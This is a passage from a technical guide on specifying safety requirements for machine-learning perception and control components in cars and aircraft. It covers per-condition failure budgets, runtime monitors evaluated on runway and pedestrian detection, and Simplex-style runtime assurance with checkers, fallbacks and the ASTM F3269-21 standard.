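Shahbeigi and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into partial operational domains, each describing one scenario. The team derives requirements for a first domain, such as a highway in sunshine, then changes one attribute at a time, such as sun to rain. It continues until the domains together cover every part of the ODD that affects the network. The team leaves out attributes that do not affect the network, perhaps air temperature, and records why. The network is considered robust if it meets the performance requirements in every domain,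 whereas AMLAS treats robustness as a separate set of requirements. The published thresholds cover only the first domain.

Domains can have different thresholds. The team multiplies each domain's share of operation by its failure probability, and the sum of these products must not exceed the component's budget. In the stop-sign example, suppose branches partly hide 1% of signs. If the team gives these signs half of the one-in-a-million budget, the network may miss at most 1 in 20,000 of them and about 1 in 2 million of the others.

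A budget of this kind protects the average driver, but if the network always misses one particular sign, a person who lives on that street will face that failure every morning. The team may therefore want an upper limit on the failure rate in each condition, however rare the condition is.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives numbers for such a division. In its example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, using a network that detects objects in laser scans ten times a second. The tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses. In the worst case, the car crashes if it then stops braking for 0.48 s, or five frames. A crash therefore takes at least 14 misses during an approach of up to 55 frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the nine-miss and five-frame figures for a different detector, but they depend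 on the car's speed, brakes and tracker, so they would have to be recalculated for another car.

Salay and colleagues count only misses of the vehicle directly ahead, and they calculate the risk separately for crowded scenes, meaning those with more than ten objects within 40 m:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest plausible share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
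| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate, from a 99% confidence interval | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames, at that upper limit | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Share of the total risk | 11% | 89% |

The network did slightly better in crowded scenes, but they dominate the calculated total because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. If the team tested 1,479 crowded frames and again measured 4.5%, the total would fall to about a ninth of its current value with no change to the network. A team can therefore use a breakdown by condition to decide where to collect data as well as where to improve the model.

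The paper's final figure is a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per state, and each state lasts a tenth of a second. Over an hour, this comes to about 0.008, or one crash in 126 hours. This upper bound is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes a stopped car at every intersection and a crash after any 14 misses, but it is still nearly 800,000 times the hourly limit in the lane-centring case.

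The calculation is not pessimistic in every respect, because it assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues consider this reasonable for typical cars, but expect a network that misses an unusual car once to keep missing it. They suggest a separate formula for unusual cars, which would make the appearance of the car ahead a condition with its own threshold.

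## Specifying monitors that detect when the component should not be trusted

Even a network that meets its thresholds will sometimes fail, so the contract also requires a monitor that detects when the component should not be trusted. Unlike the shower's thermometer, a monitor for a camera network must rely on indirect signs of trouble, and some of those signs are visible only to a team with access to the network's internals.

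### Three kinds of monitor

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they detect. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the operating conditions are within the declared limits. An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. An error monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong on this particular input.

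An ODD monitor compares measurements such as altitude and speed with fixed limits, as the one in the DLR flight trials did. Engineers can write and verify it as ordinary code. An out-of-distribution monitor needs only the input while running, but the team needs the training data, or statistics calculated from it, to set the limits. Error monitors use many different signals, so the access they need varies most.

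| Monitor | What it examines | What the team needs | Works on a sealed black box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Conditions such as altitude, speed and weather | Other sensors and the declared limits | Yes |
| Out-of-distribution monitor | Properties of the input, such as brightness | Training data or statistics from it | Yes, if the supplier shares the statistics |
| Error monitor using consistency | Implausible outputs or sudden jumps | The outputs | Yes |
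| Error monitor using confidence | The score the network attaches to each output | The scores | Only if the component reports them |
| Error monitor using internal features | Values calculated inside the network | Access to the network's layers | No |
| Error monitor trained on past errors | The input or the operating conditions | Many inputs with known correct outputs | Yes |

Many published "out-of-distribution detectors" use confidence scores or internal features. Dario and colleagues class these detectors as error monitors, because an odd value inside the network may come from a strange input or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly. An integrator who orders an out-of-distribution monitor for a sealed component should therefore check that it uses only the input.

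According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), EASA's guidance distinguishes between monitoring the input, the output and the "situation representation", which is the model's internal picture of the scene. An integrator with a sealed component can monitor only the input and the output. The paper proposes monitoring the internal picture and rejecting an image if the features the network normally relies on are absent. The paper calls such an image "out of model scope". Dario and colleagues use nearly the same phrase for any input on which the model is wrong, so a requirement that uses the phrase has to define it.

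### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A network can make mistakes on familiar inputs and still handle unfamiliar ones correctly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The network is right on 93.7% of the original test images and on 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness.

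Suppose a monitor is given 1,000 original images and 1,000 brightened ones, and it rejects all the brightened images as unfamiliar and accepts all the originals. The rejected images include 804 that the network classified correctly, and the accepted ones include 63 that it got wrong. The monitor has detected unfamiliar images perfectly but missed about a quarter of the network's 259 errors.

Guérin and colleagues repeated this test with three collections of photographs, two network designs, and three types of unfamiliar images: new classes of object, altered images, and images manipulated to cause errors. This gave 54 combinations. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that identified them perfectly. Even with new classes, where the network necessarily mislabels every unfamiliar image, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in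 most tests. It did worse on altered and manipulated images. They also compared six real monitors and found that the monitors ranked differently at detecting unfamiliar inputs than at detecting wrong outputs. A team that picks the winner of an out-of-distribution benchmark may therefore not get the monitor that catches the most errors.

Real detectors are also far from perfect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used 14 image classifiers to test common detectors based on the network's own scores. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Li and colleagues explain that a network trained to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck, because its training does not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from both. Conversely, a network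 can be uncertain about a familiar photograph that shows several objects. Calling such a detector an error monitor does not solve the problem, because labelling a dog as a truck is also an error.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that teams should judge monitors by the errors they catch. This is the right test wherever the team knows the correct outputs, but a check for unfamiliar inputs is still needed. An error monitor's measured detection rate, like the error rate p, holds only for inputs similar to those in the tests. A correct output on an unfamiliar input may be luck, and the team has no evidence of how often the component will be right on such inputs. A safety case can therefore justify rejecting them as a precaution, provided the team counts the correct outputs it loses.

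### The runway-detection experiment

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used LARD, a public dataset, and kept only its synthetic images, which come from Google Earth Studio. They kept the 7,868 of 12,212 training images (64%) that met the position and attitude limits in the ODD and divided them by runway, with 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five runways for validation. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 other runways, including some outside the ODD.

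The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small network that processes images fast enough to use during flight. An output counted as correct only if the overlap between the detector's box and the true runway was at least 70%, measured as in the DLR trials. If the detector missed a runway or drew an extra box, the whole image counted as an error.

The three monitors worked in sequence:

- The ODD monitor checked six values: the distance to the runway (0.08 to 3 nautical miles), the vertical and lateral angles of the approach path, and the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. The ODD also required clear daylight, but the dataset had no weather information to check.
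- The out-of-distribution monitor calculated the four image properties from the DLR trials: brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. It rejected an image if any of them was extreme compared with the training images.
- The error monitor examined values from the last layer of the network. The researchers had recorded these values for correct detections in training, grouped them and noted the range of each group. The monitor rejected a detection whose values fell outside all the ranges.

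They scored the monitors with three measures that Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, had introduced. In this experiment, each is a share of all test images:

> safety gain = wrong outputs rejected ÷ all images
>
> residual hazard = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all images
>
> availability cost = correct outputs rejected ÷ all images

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the detector's own error rate, which was 0.202. (The paper also gives a recall of 0.781. Since every image contains one runway, that would imply errors on at least 21.9% of images, but the difference is too small to affect the comparisons below.)

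The first three columns of figures in the table come from the paper, and the other three are calculated from them. Safety gain plus availability cost gives the share of images rejected. Multiplying that share by 0.202 gives the safety gain from rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Safety gain from random rejection | Error rate among accepted images |
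|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 0.041 | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 0.039 | 19.9% |
| Error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 0.021 | 18.1% |
| ODD and error | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 0.056 | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 0.082 | 17.7% |

The three monitors together cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, a safety gain of 0.097. But they rejected 40.8% of the images, and the detector was still wrong on 17.7% of those they accepted. Rejecting the same share at random would have given a safety gain of 0.082, so most of the gain came from how many images the monitors rejected rather than which ones.

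Only the error monitor clearly did better than chance on its own. It caught about 41 more of the images the component got wrong than random rejection would have. The ODD monitor caught about ten more and the out-of-distribution monitor about five more, differences small enough to be luck. Adding the out-of-distribution monitor to the other two raised the share of rejected images from 27.7% to 40.8% without lowering the error rate among accepted images.

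These measures unfairly penalize the ODD monitor for every correct output it rejects, although the contract requires the system to reject inputs outside the envelope whether or not the network happens to be right. The 19.6% error rate that remains after ODD monitoring is more worrying. The detector fails on about one image in five even when the aircraft's position and attitude are within limits, and no check of those limits can fix that.

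The out-of-distribution monitor may have rejected so many images because its limits came from only 22 runways. If it used the paper's example cutoff of 1% at each end of the range for all four properties, it would reject at most about 8% of the training images, but it rejected 19.1% of the test images. A false-alarm rate measured on training data can therefore be far too low.

### When zero residual hazard means rejecting everything

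Dario and colleagues then altered the test images with extra brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. They tested only the other two monitors because the position and attitude data were unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not detect the alterations.

The out-of-distribution monitor had a residual hazard of zero on six of the 15 altered sets. On five of those six, the safety gain and the availability cost add up to 1, which means that the monitor rejected every image. On the sixth, which had the mildest noise, it rejected 99.8%. Any monitor that rejects every image will have a residual hazard of zero. Rejecting everything may be sensible under the strongest noise, where the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images. Under the mildest noise, however, the detector was right on 68.1% of images, and the monitor rejected almost all of those correct outputs.

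On six of the nine remaining sets, the monitor caught slightly fewer errors than randomly rejecting the same share of images would have. In medium fog, for example, it detected the fog and rejected 78.6% of the images, but the network was wrong on 29% of the accepted images, compared with 26% of the whole set.

The error monitor failed on noisy images. Under the strongest noise, its safety gain was 0.047 and the residual hazard was 0.769. This is probably because the monitor examines the values behind each box the detector draws, so it has nothing to examine when noise hides the runway and the detector draws no box. A team mainly concerned about missed objects should check that its error monitor can raise an alarm when the detector reports nothing.

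Dario and colleagues recommend using the monitors in sequence, because the out-of-distribution monitor rejects badly altered images before they reach the error monitor. They also judge that availability is still too low for safety-critical systems. The experiment used simple monitors and one small detector, so it does not show how well the best monitors could do. Its lesson for requirements is that a limit on residual hazard means little unless the team also limits the loss of availability.

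### Monitors trained on past errors

A team can also train a monitor to recognise the situations in which the component fails. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) uses this approach to find the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD), which it defines as the conditions under which using the component does not endanger the system. The monitor uses a sequence of observations to predict whether the system is about to leave the ODD. Torfah and Seshia search for cases in which this prediction is wrong and use them to refine the monitor. The method requires no access to the component's internals, and they tried it on an automated-driving case.

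A monitor that learns the boundary may be another network nobody can interpret. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* presents a monitor that avoids this problem by learning readable rules from conditions such as weather, type of road, time of day and image contrast. One rule might be that the detector is reliable on a city street in clear daylight with a contrast near 0.67. Engineers can review each rule, compare it with the ODD and keep training the monitor after the component changes. On the paper's driving data, the monitor improved safety more than competing monitors while keeping the system available.

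In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) trained a monitor on deliberately degraded images. They took 4,110 images of German speed-limit signs and added haze and blur at five levels each, including zero. This produced 25 versions of the set, or 102,750 images. They measured a sign classifier's accuracy on each version and gave every image in that version the same label: "normal operation" for an accuracy of at least 70%, "reduced speed" for 40% to 70%, and "stop" for less than 40%. They then trained a second network to predict the label from the image, and it was right 92% of the time.

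That result is weaker than it sounds. Fifteen of the 25 versions were labelled "normal", so a monitor that always output "normal" would be right 60% of the time. The labels also describe the amount of haze and blur rather than the classifier's errors. If the classifier gets 30% of a version's images wrong, the monitor is still scored as correct for accepting all of them. The researchers also mixed the degraded images before splitting them, so the training set contained other versions of nearly every sign image in the test set. Vardal and colleagues present the work as a demonstration of the process and call for more realistic tests.

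In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) instead labelled about 64,000 photographs by whether a person detector had missed anyone in them. Their monitor compares the detector's internal features with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and rejects the image if the two differ too much. They set the threshold so that the monitor would reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone.

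The person detector found 64.3% of the people in all 2,693 test photographs and 84.5% of the people in the photographs the monitor accepted. Three conventional out-of-distribution detectors raised the figure only to about 65%, which supports Guérin and colleagues' argument that monitors should not target unfamiliar inputs.

Despite its 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor rejects images containing at least 24% of all the people. The component finds 64.3% of the people in all images and 84.5% of those in accepted images. The people it finds in accepted images can be at most 64.3% of the total, so accepted images contain at most 0.643 ÷ 0.845 = 76% of all the people. A car with this monitor would need another way to drive safely past a large share of the people it meets.

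The same study gives a rough estimate of how much a monitor's performance drops when the detector is a black box. A monitor trained on the same labels but given only DINO's description of the image reached 69.1%. When Zimmermann and colleagues added the detector's internal features but replaced their comparison method with an ordinary classifier, the monitor reached 83.7%. Most of the improvement thus came from access to the internals, which an integrator may be able to negotiate with the supplier.

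The improvement was much smaller on unfamiliar images. On six other sets, which included cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the average share of people found rose from 29.1% without a monitor to 34.2% among accepted images. In bad weather, the case most relevant to driving, the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. These results do not support the 85% given in the paper's conclusion for both ordinary and unfamiliar images.

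### What a monitor requirement has to state

"The system shall detect unreliable outputs" would permit every monitor described above, including one that rejects every image. A testable requirement has to identify the failures the monitor must catch and state how many it may miss, how often it may raise a false alarm, how quickly it must react and which data the team will use to measure all this. For the runway detector, with invented figures, it might look like this:

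| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target failure | Inside the ODD, the detector's box is missing or fails the 70% overlap test for ten images in a row |
| Detection rate | At least 95% of these failures, shown with 95% confidence |
| False-alarm rate | At most 1 in 200 approaches without such a failure |
| Delay | Alarm within 0.5 s of the tenth image; a later alarm counts as a miss |
| Data | Approaches to runways that neither the detector nor the monitor saw in training, with separate results for each light and weather condition |
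| Loss of the monitor | No verdict for 0.2 s counts as an alarm |

A monitor's detection rate is meaningful only for failures the team can name and test. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that no dataset represents everything outside a component's intended scope. A team can therefore measure how often a general out-of-scope detector raises false alarms, but not what share of all out-of-scope inputs it catches. The team can estimate that share for a detector aimed at a specific cause. In the paper's example, a component is intended only for Germany, and half of its out-of-scope use happens abroad. A position check that catches 99% of those cases catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope use. The ODD monitor and the out-of-distribution monitor each need their own detection target, such as "altitude below 20 m" or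 "edge value below 0.05".

The required **detection rate** follows from the failure budget. As with the painkiller pump, the residual hazard is the component's failure rate e multiplied by the share of failures the safeguard misses. Suppose the runway detector fails in one approach out of 1,000, and the budget allows one undetected failure in 20,000 approaches. The monitor then has to catch 95% of the failures. If the team can show only that it catches 80%, they have to reduce the detector's failure rate to one in 4,000.

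**False-alarm rate.** If F is the share of correct outputs that the monitor rejects, false alarms reduce availability by (1 − e) × F. In 20,000 approaches, the example permits about 100 false alarms for 19 genuine ones, so pilots would learn that most alarms are false. A three-minute approach at ten images a second has 1,800 images. To stay within one false alarm in 200 approaches, the monitor may wrongly reject only about one image in 360,000, if false alarms occur independently. The three monitors in the runway experiment together rejected 39% of the correct outputs.

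How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on what they cost. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, derived a break-even rate for robot arms that stop and start again after an alarm. In words, it is:

> highest worthwhile false-alarm rate = failures per success × share detected × saving per detected failure ÷ cost per false alarm

For the robots studied, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would break even only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. The real monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons on the usual measures of detection and timing, but none of the 15 that tested whether acting on their alarms was better than never intervening. A failed attempt in these simulations only wasted time. Where a missed failure can injure someone, the benefit of catching it is much larger, so more false alarms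 are acceptable. With the runway figures, and a benefit ten times the loss from a false alarm, the break-even false-alarm rate is about 1 ÷ 999 × 0.95 × 10 = 0.95%.

Engineers also have to be careful when they count false alarms in service. An alarm that leads the pilot to abort a landing can look unnecessary because nothing bad happens afterwards. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that an alarm is not false just because it prevented a failure. The team needs recordings that show whether the detector was wrong.

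**Delay.** The requirement should set a deadline for every alarm, early enough for the fallback to act within time T. A limit on the average delay is not enough, because nine alarms after 0.1 s and one after 5 s average only 0.59 s, and the last one may come too late to help. *ReAP* (2026) measures timeliness by the average time of the first alarm and counts a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run, which works for comparing monitors. Vardal and colleagues suggest waiting for several high-risk inputs before raising an alarm, which reduces false alarms but uses up part of time T.

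*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists ways in which monitors themselves fail, including outdated information, wrong thresholds and interrupted service. A monitor that has stopped reporting looks the same as one that has found no problem, so the monitor needs to report its result regularly, and the requirement has to specify what the system does if a report doesn't arrive. The paper also recommends stating how often each signal is updated and who has the authority to resolve an alarm.

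Testing each image separately, as in the runway experiment, does not show whether the monitor prevents accidents. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes simulations that run the same scenario with and without the monitor, so that engineers can count the dangerous situations it avoided and its unnecessary interventions. To show a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, the team needs 59 independent failures if the monitor catches every one, and more if it misses any. If the detector fails in one approach out of 1,000, collecting 59 failures takes about 59,000 approaches. Most teams will have to provoke failures with fog, blur or unusual runways instead. The measured detection rate then applies only to the failures they provoked, so the requirement should list them.

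## Bounding the output with a checker and a fallback

The monitors for camera networks raise an alarm when indirect signs suggest that the network is wrong. For a network that issues commands, engineers can use a more direct test. A monitor computes where a command would take the system and blocks the command if the system could not recover from there. The test works on a network that cannot be inspected because it doesn't depend on why the network issued the command.

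Runtime assurance is an architecture in which a trusted checker and fallback limit the behaviour of a function that nobody has shown to be safe. It repeats four steps, often many times a second:

1. The network proposes a command.
2. The checker predicts the result and tests whether the fallback could still keep the system safe.
3. If it could, the switch passes on the network's command. If not, the switch passes on the fallback's command instead.
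4. Once the system is well clear of the limit, the switch can return control to the network.

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first used it to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. A simple controller took over if the new one misbehaved. The simple controller does not have to do the same job, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. For example, the fallback for a self-driving taxi only needs to stop the car rather than complete the trip, and engineers can verify a program that does only that.

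In one version already in service, the untrusted function is a human pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 student who passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Automatic ground collision avoidance, designed for such cases, leaves the pilot in control until a crash is imminent, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force introduced it on the F-16 in 2014–15 and on the F-35 in late 2019, and NASA then credited it with saving nine lives.

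### The recoverable set and a stopping example

The recoverable set contains every state from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits from then on. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, test whether an aircraft's state belongs to this set by simulating the fallback from that state:

> margin = the smaller of h_b(x(τ)) and the lowest value of h(x(θ)) for θ from 0 to τ

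Here x(θ) is the state after the fallback has flown the aircraft for θ seconds, and h is the distance to the nearest limit, such as a minimum altitude. The function h_b is zero or more only in states where the fallback can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. A margin of zero or more therefore means the aircraft breaks no limit for τ seconds and then reaches a state where it can remain safe.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, one line of arithmetic replaces the simulation, because the fallback brakes to a standstill and a parked car stays put:

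> required distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking) + speed × delay + range error

At 15 m/s, with braking of 6 m/s², a delay of 0.3 s and a range error of 1 m, the required distance is 18.75 + 4.5 + 1 = 24.25 m. The checker must act when the measured distance falls to that value.

The 0.3 s might consist of 0.1 s until the next check, 0.05 s to run the check and switch, and 0.15 s for the brakes to build up force. The checker also has to account for the effect of the network's command during that time. At 25 m, it can accept a command to hold 15 m/s. It has to reject a command to accelerate at 2 m/s², because the car would reach 15.6 m/s before the brakes took effect and would need about 25.9 m to stop.

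The result holds only if the car can brake as hard as assumed. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) considers a vehicle that drives from dry asphalt onto a slippery patch. If the patch halves the car's deceleration to 3 m/s², the car needs 43 m to stop. If the checker waits until the obstacle is 24.25 m away, the car can hit it at up to 10.6 m/s (38 km/h). The team can exclude slippery roads from the envelope, measure the grip while driving or always assume the lower deceleration.

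The formula also assumes that the obstacle does not move. The car takes 2.8 s to stop, and an oncoming cyclist at 5 m/s covers 14 m in that time. The checker would therefore have to act at 38.25 m, and the cyclist could still ride into the stationary car.

### What ASTM F3269-21 requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, turns this design into numbered requirements. ASTM wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft. It distinguishes two limits. The system must never cross the "predefined bounds", and any violation counts as a failure of the runtime assurance system, whatever the network did to cause it. The fallback takes over at the "trigger threshold", which lies inside those bounds. In the stopping example, the bound is contact with the obstacle and the threshold is 24.25 m.

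The practice also requires an input manager, which checks sensor data before the checker and fallback use it. The input manager rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360°, and compares independent measurements with each other.

Designers have to work out where the architecture protects the system, which means the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one fallback can respond to it. Suppose a car's checker works everywhere except in heavy snow, and its fallback brakes well enough everywhere except on ice. The car may then drive only where there is neither heavy snow nor ice. Designers must close any gap with a new monitor or fallback, or forbid operation there, according to *ASTM F3269*, an account of the revision by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of its working group.

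Nagarajan and colleagues also say that if the hazard assessment requires level A for the network's function, the checker, switch and fallback must all be developed to level A. The manufacturer can then improve the network after certification with fewer changes to the approval. An authority may still not accept a learned component in such a function, given EASA's current ceiling.

A team needs more than the mandatory clauses of F3269-21, because several important points are only recommendations. Designers "should" set an acceptable false-alarm rate and "should" prevent frequent switching, and the fallback "should" warn when it is unavailable. A system could meet every "shall" and still switch to the fallback too often to be usable.

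The team could write the following requirements for the stopping example. The obstacle height and the figures for false alarms and for returning control are invented.

| Part | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Checker | Every 0.1 s, it shall reject the network's command if the measured distance is less than v² ÷ 12 + 0.3v + 1 m, where v is the highest speed in m/s that the car could reach before braking |
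| | It shall detect every stationary obstacle at least 0.5 m tall in the car's lane at 26 m or closer |
| | It shall cause at most one unnecessary intervention per 1,000 km |
| Switch | It shall pass on commands from exactly one source at all times |
| | It shall select the fallback within 0.05 s of a rejection, or when a verdict is overdue |
| | It shall return control only after the measured distance has exceeded the required distance by 5 m for 2 s, or after the car has stopped and a person has released it |
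| Fallback | It shall reach braking of 6 m/s² within 0.15 s and hold it to a standstill on every road surface in the envelope |
| | It shall be ready at all times and use no output of the network |
| | It shall report any loss of braking force before the next check, so that the checker can use a lower figure |

The 12 in the checker's v² ÷ 12 term is twice the 6 m/s² of braking that the fallback must provide. If the brake supplier later promises only 5 m/s², the divisor falls to 10 and the car needs 28 m at 15 m/s, so the 26 m detection range is also too short. The requirements file should link these entries so that a change to one leads someone to review the others.

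### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

With a switch, the network has full control at one moment and none at the next. A shield, also called a safety filter, changes the network's command only as far as safety requires. Some shields solve an optimisation problem at every step to find the safe command closest to the proposed one. Singletary and colleagues use a cheaper method, which mixes the proposed command with the fallback's:

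> command = (1 − λ) × proposal + λ × fallback, where λ = e^(−β × margin)

The constant β sets how early the correction begins. Suppose the car in the stopping example uses β = 0.5 per metre, and its network commands a constant speed. With 10 m to spare, λ is below 1% and the driver notices nothing. With 2 m to spare, λ is 0.37 and the car brakes at 2.2 m/s². With nothing to spare, λ is 1 and the car brakes fully.

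Singletary and colleagues tested the method on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, during five flights in September 2024. The limits covered altitude, position and the g-force on the pilot. For altitude and position, the fallback was a level 180-degree turn, which holds the altitude and takes the aircraft away from a boundary. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the system kept the aircraft between them. The paper reports success on all 14 test points.

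The g-force test went less well than that total suggests, because the aircraft overshot the limits of 0.2 g and 4 g by fractions of a g. The system enforced these limits by keeping the command within them. That is enough in the paper's mathematical model of the aircraft, but in flight the controls lagged behind the command. If 4 g were a limit that the aircraft must never exceed, the team would have to cap the command below 4 g, by a margin based on measured overshoots.

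A human pilot gave all the commands in these tests. The flights are good evidence that the filter can correct hostile commands, but they don't show how often it would have to correct a network.

Shields and switches have different weaknesses. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, write that safety filters need optimisation during operation and can cause chattering (rapid changes back and forth). With Simplex, the network's freedom depends on the size of the set of states from which engineers can prove the fallback will recover. In the stopping example, a fallback that brakes at 8 m/s² would let the network keep control down to 19.56 m. Jäger and colleagues enlarge the set by choosing among several fallbacks to suit current conditions. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults,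 and it protected a mobile robot's learned controller.

### Checking what a network perceives

A checker can use physics to calculate a car's braking distance, but it needs another source of information to check a perception network's report that the road is clear. That source can be less precise than the network. Suppose a taxiing aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline. A position estimate with an error of 2 m is too coarse for smooth steering, but a checker can use it to stop the aircraft when it appears to be 6 m off, or somewhat earlier to allow for the delay.

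Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes such a checker for the TaxiNet taxiing system. Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network:

- The preferred monitor added up velocity measurements from GPS.
- A conventional vision program looked for the centreline's edges and pattern. It took over when GPS was missing or less accurate, and it also corrected the GPS estimate.
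- An inertial monitor added up accelerations when neither of the others was available. Its errors grow quickly: a constant error of 0.02 m/s² puts the estimate off by 1 m after 10 s and by 4 m after 20 s.

The system used the monitor with the highest estimated confidence and commanded normal speed, slow or halt. Driving slowly shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. With the figures from the stopping example, halving the speed to 7.5 m/s reduces the required distance from 24.25 m to 7.9 m, so slowing early can avoid many halts.

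To provoke failures, the team trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, and they did the same at noon for a network trained only on afternoon images. Cofer's presentation gives no failure rates, so the trials show that the architecture can work but not how reliably. Torens and colleagues add that the published work gives little detail on how the system checked the images that the conventional vision program used. Cofer also questions whether engineers can always build monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network.

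Taxiing trials have continued with people as the fallback. In 2025, Boeing demonstrated machine-learning-based taxi and runway-safety systems on a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that the tests are part of a project with EASA to establish the regulatory requirements. Boeing (2025) expects pilots to monitor the airplane and its surroundings constantly, as they do with an autopilot in flight. Pilots can see a truck on the taxiway that no GPS monitor would detect, but their reaction time becomes part of the delay.

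### Letting the checker use the network's output

Perception Simplex, an architecture for cars, checks the network against independent data from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A conventional program searches the lidar data for obstacles of any kind and stops the car if the network has missed one. Engineers can prove that the program detects an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. The proof therefore covers more distant obstacles only if they are taller, which limits the car's speed. If it covers a low obstacle only up to 15 m away, the car in the stopping example may drive no faster than 11.3 m/s.

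This checker has no information about lanes, so it also stops the car for harmless obstacles in the next lane. The driving network detects lanes, but safety standards bar the checker from relying on such unverified outputs. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, prove that the checker may use them without weakening its protection against missed obstacles, provided that several conditions hold:

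- Every action that the checker accepts is in fact safe.
- The car starts in a recoverable state, and from every such state the checker has a safe action that leads to another one.
- The checker's software stays within the conditions for which its own proofs hold.
- The checker uses only network outputs that are independent of the function it checks, meaning that neither feeds into the other, directly or through other functions.

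The independence condition rules out, for example, a program that cleans the lidar data before the network looks for obstacles. If that program removed a pedestrian from the data and the checker used the same cleaned data, the network and the checker would both miss the pedestrian. Lane detection qualifies because it neither uses the list of obstacles nor contributes to it. The application to cars also assumes obstacles are stationary and sensors work, and the evaluation assumes lane detection is correct.

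Bansal and colleagues tested the design in the CARLA driving simulator, with ten runs per setting. They made the network miss a stationary obstacle, either in the car's own lane or in the next one.

| Result | Network alone | Checker without lane data | Checker with the network's lane data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in own lane: runs with a collision | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle in own lane: routes completed | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
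| Obstacle in next lane: runs with a collision | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle in next lane: routes completed | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Obstacle in next lane: average time for completed routes | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

Lane data raised the share of completed routes from 10% to 70% because the car could ease off the accelerator instead of braking to a stop. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only ten runs, the true completion rate with lane data could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

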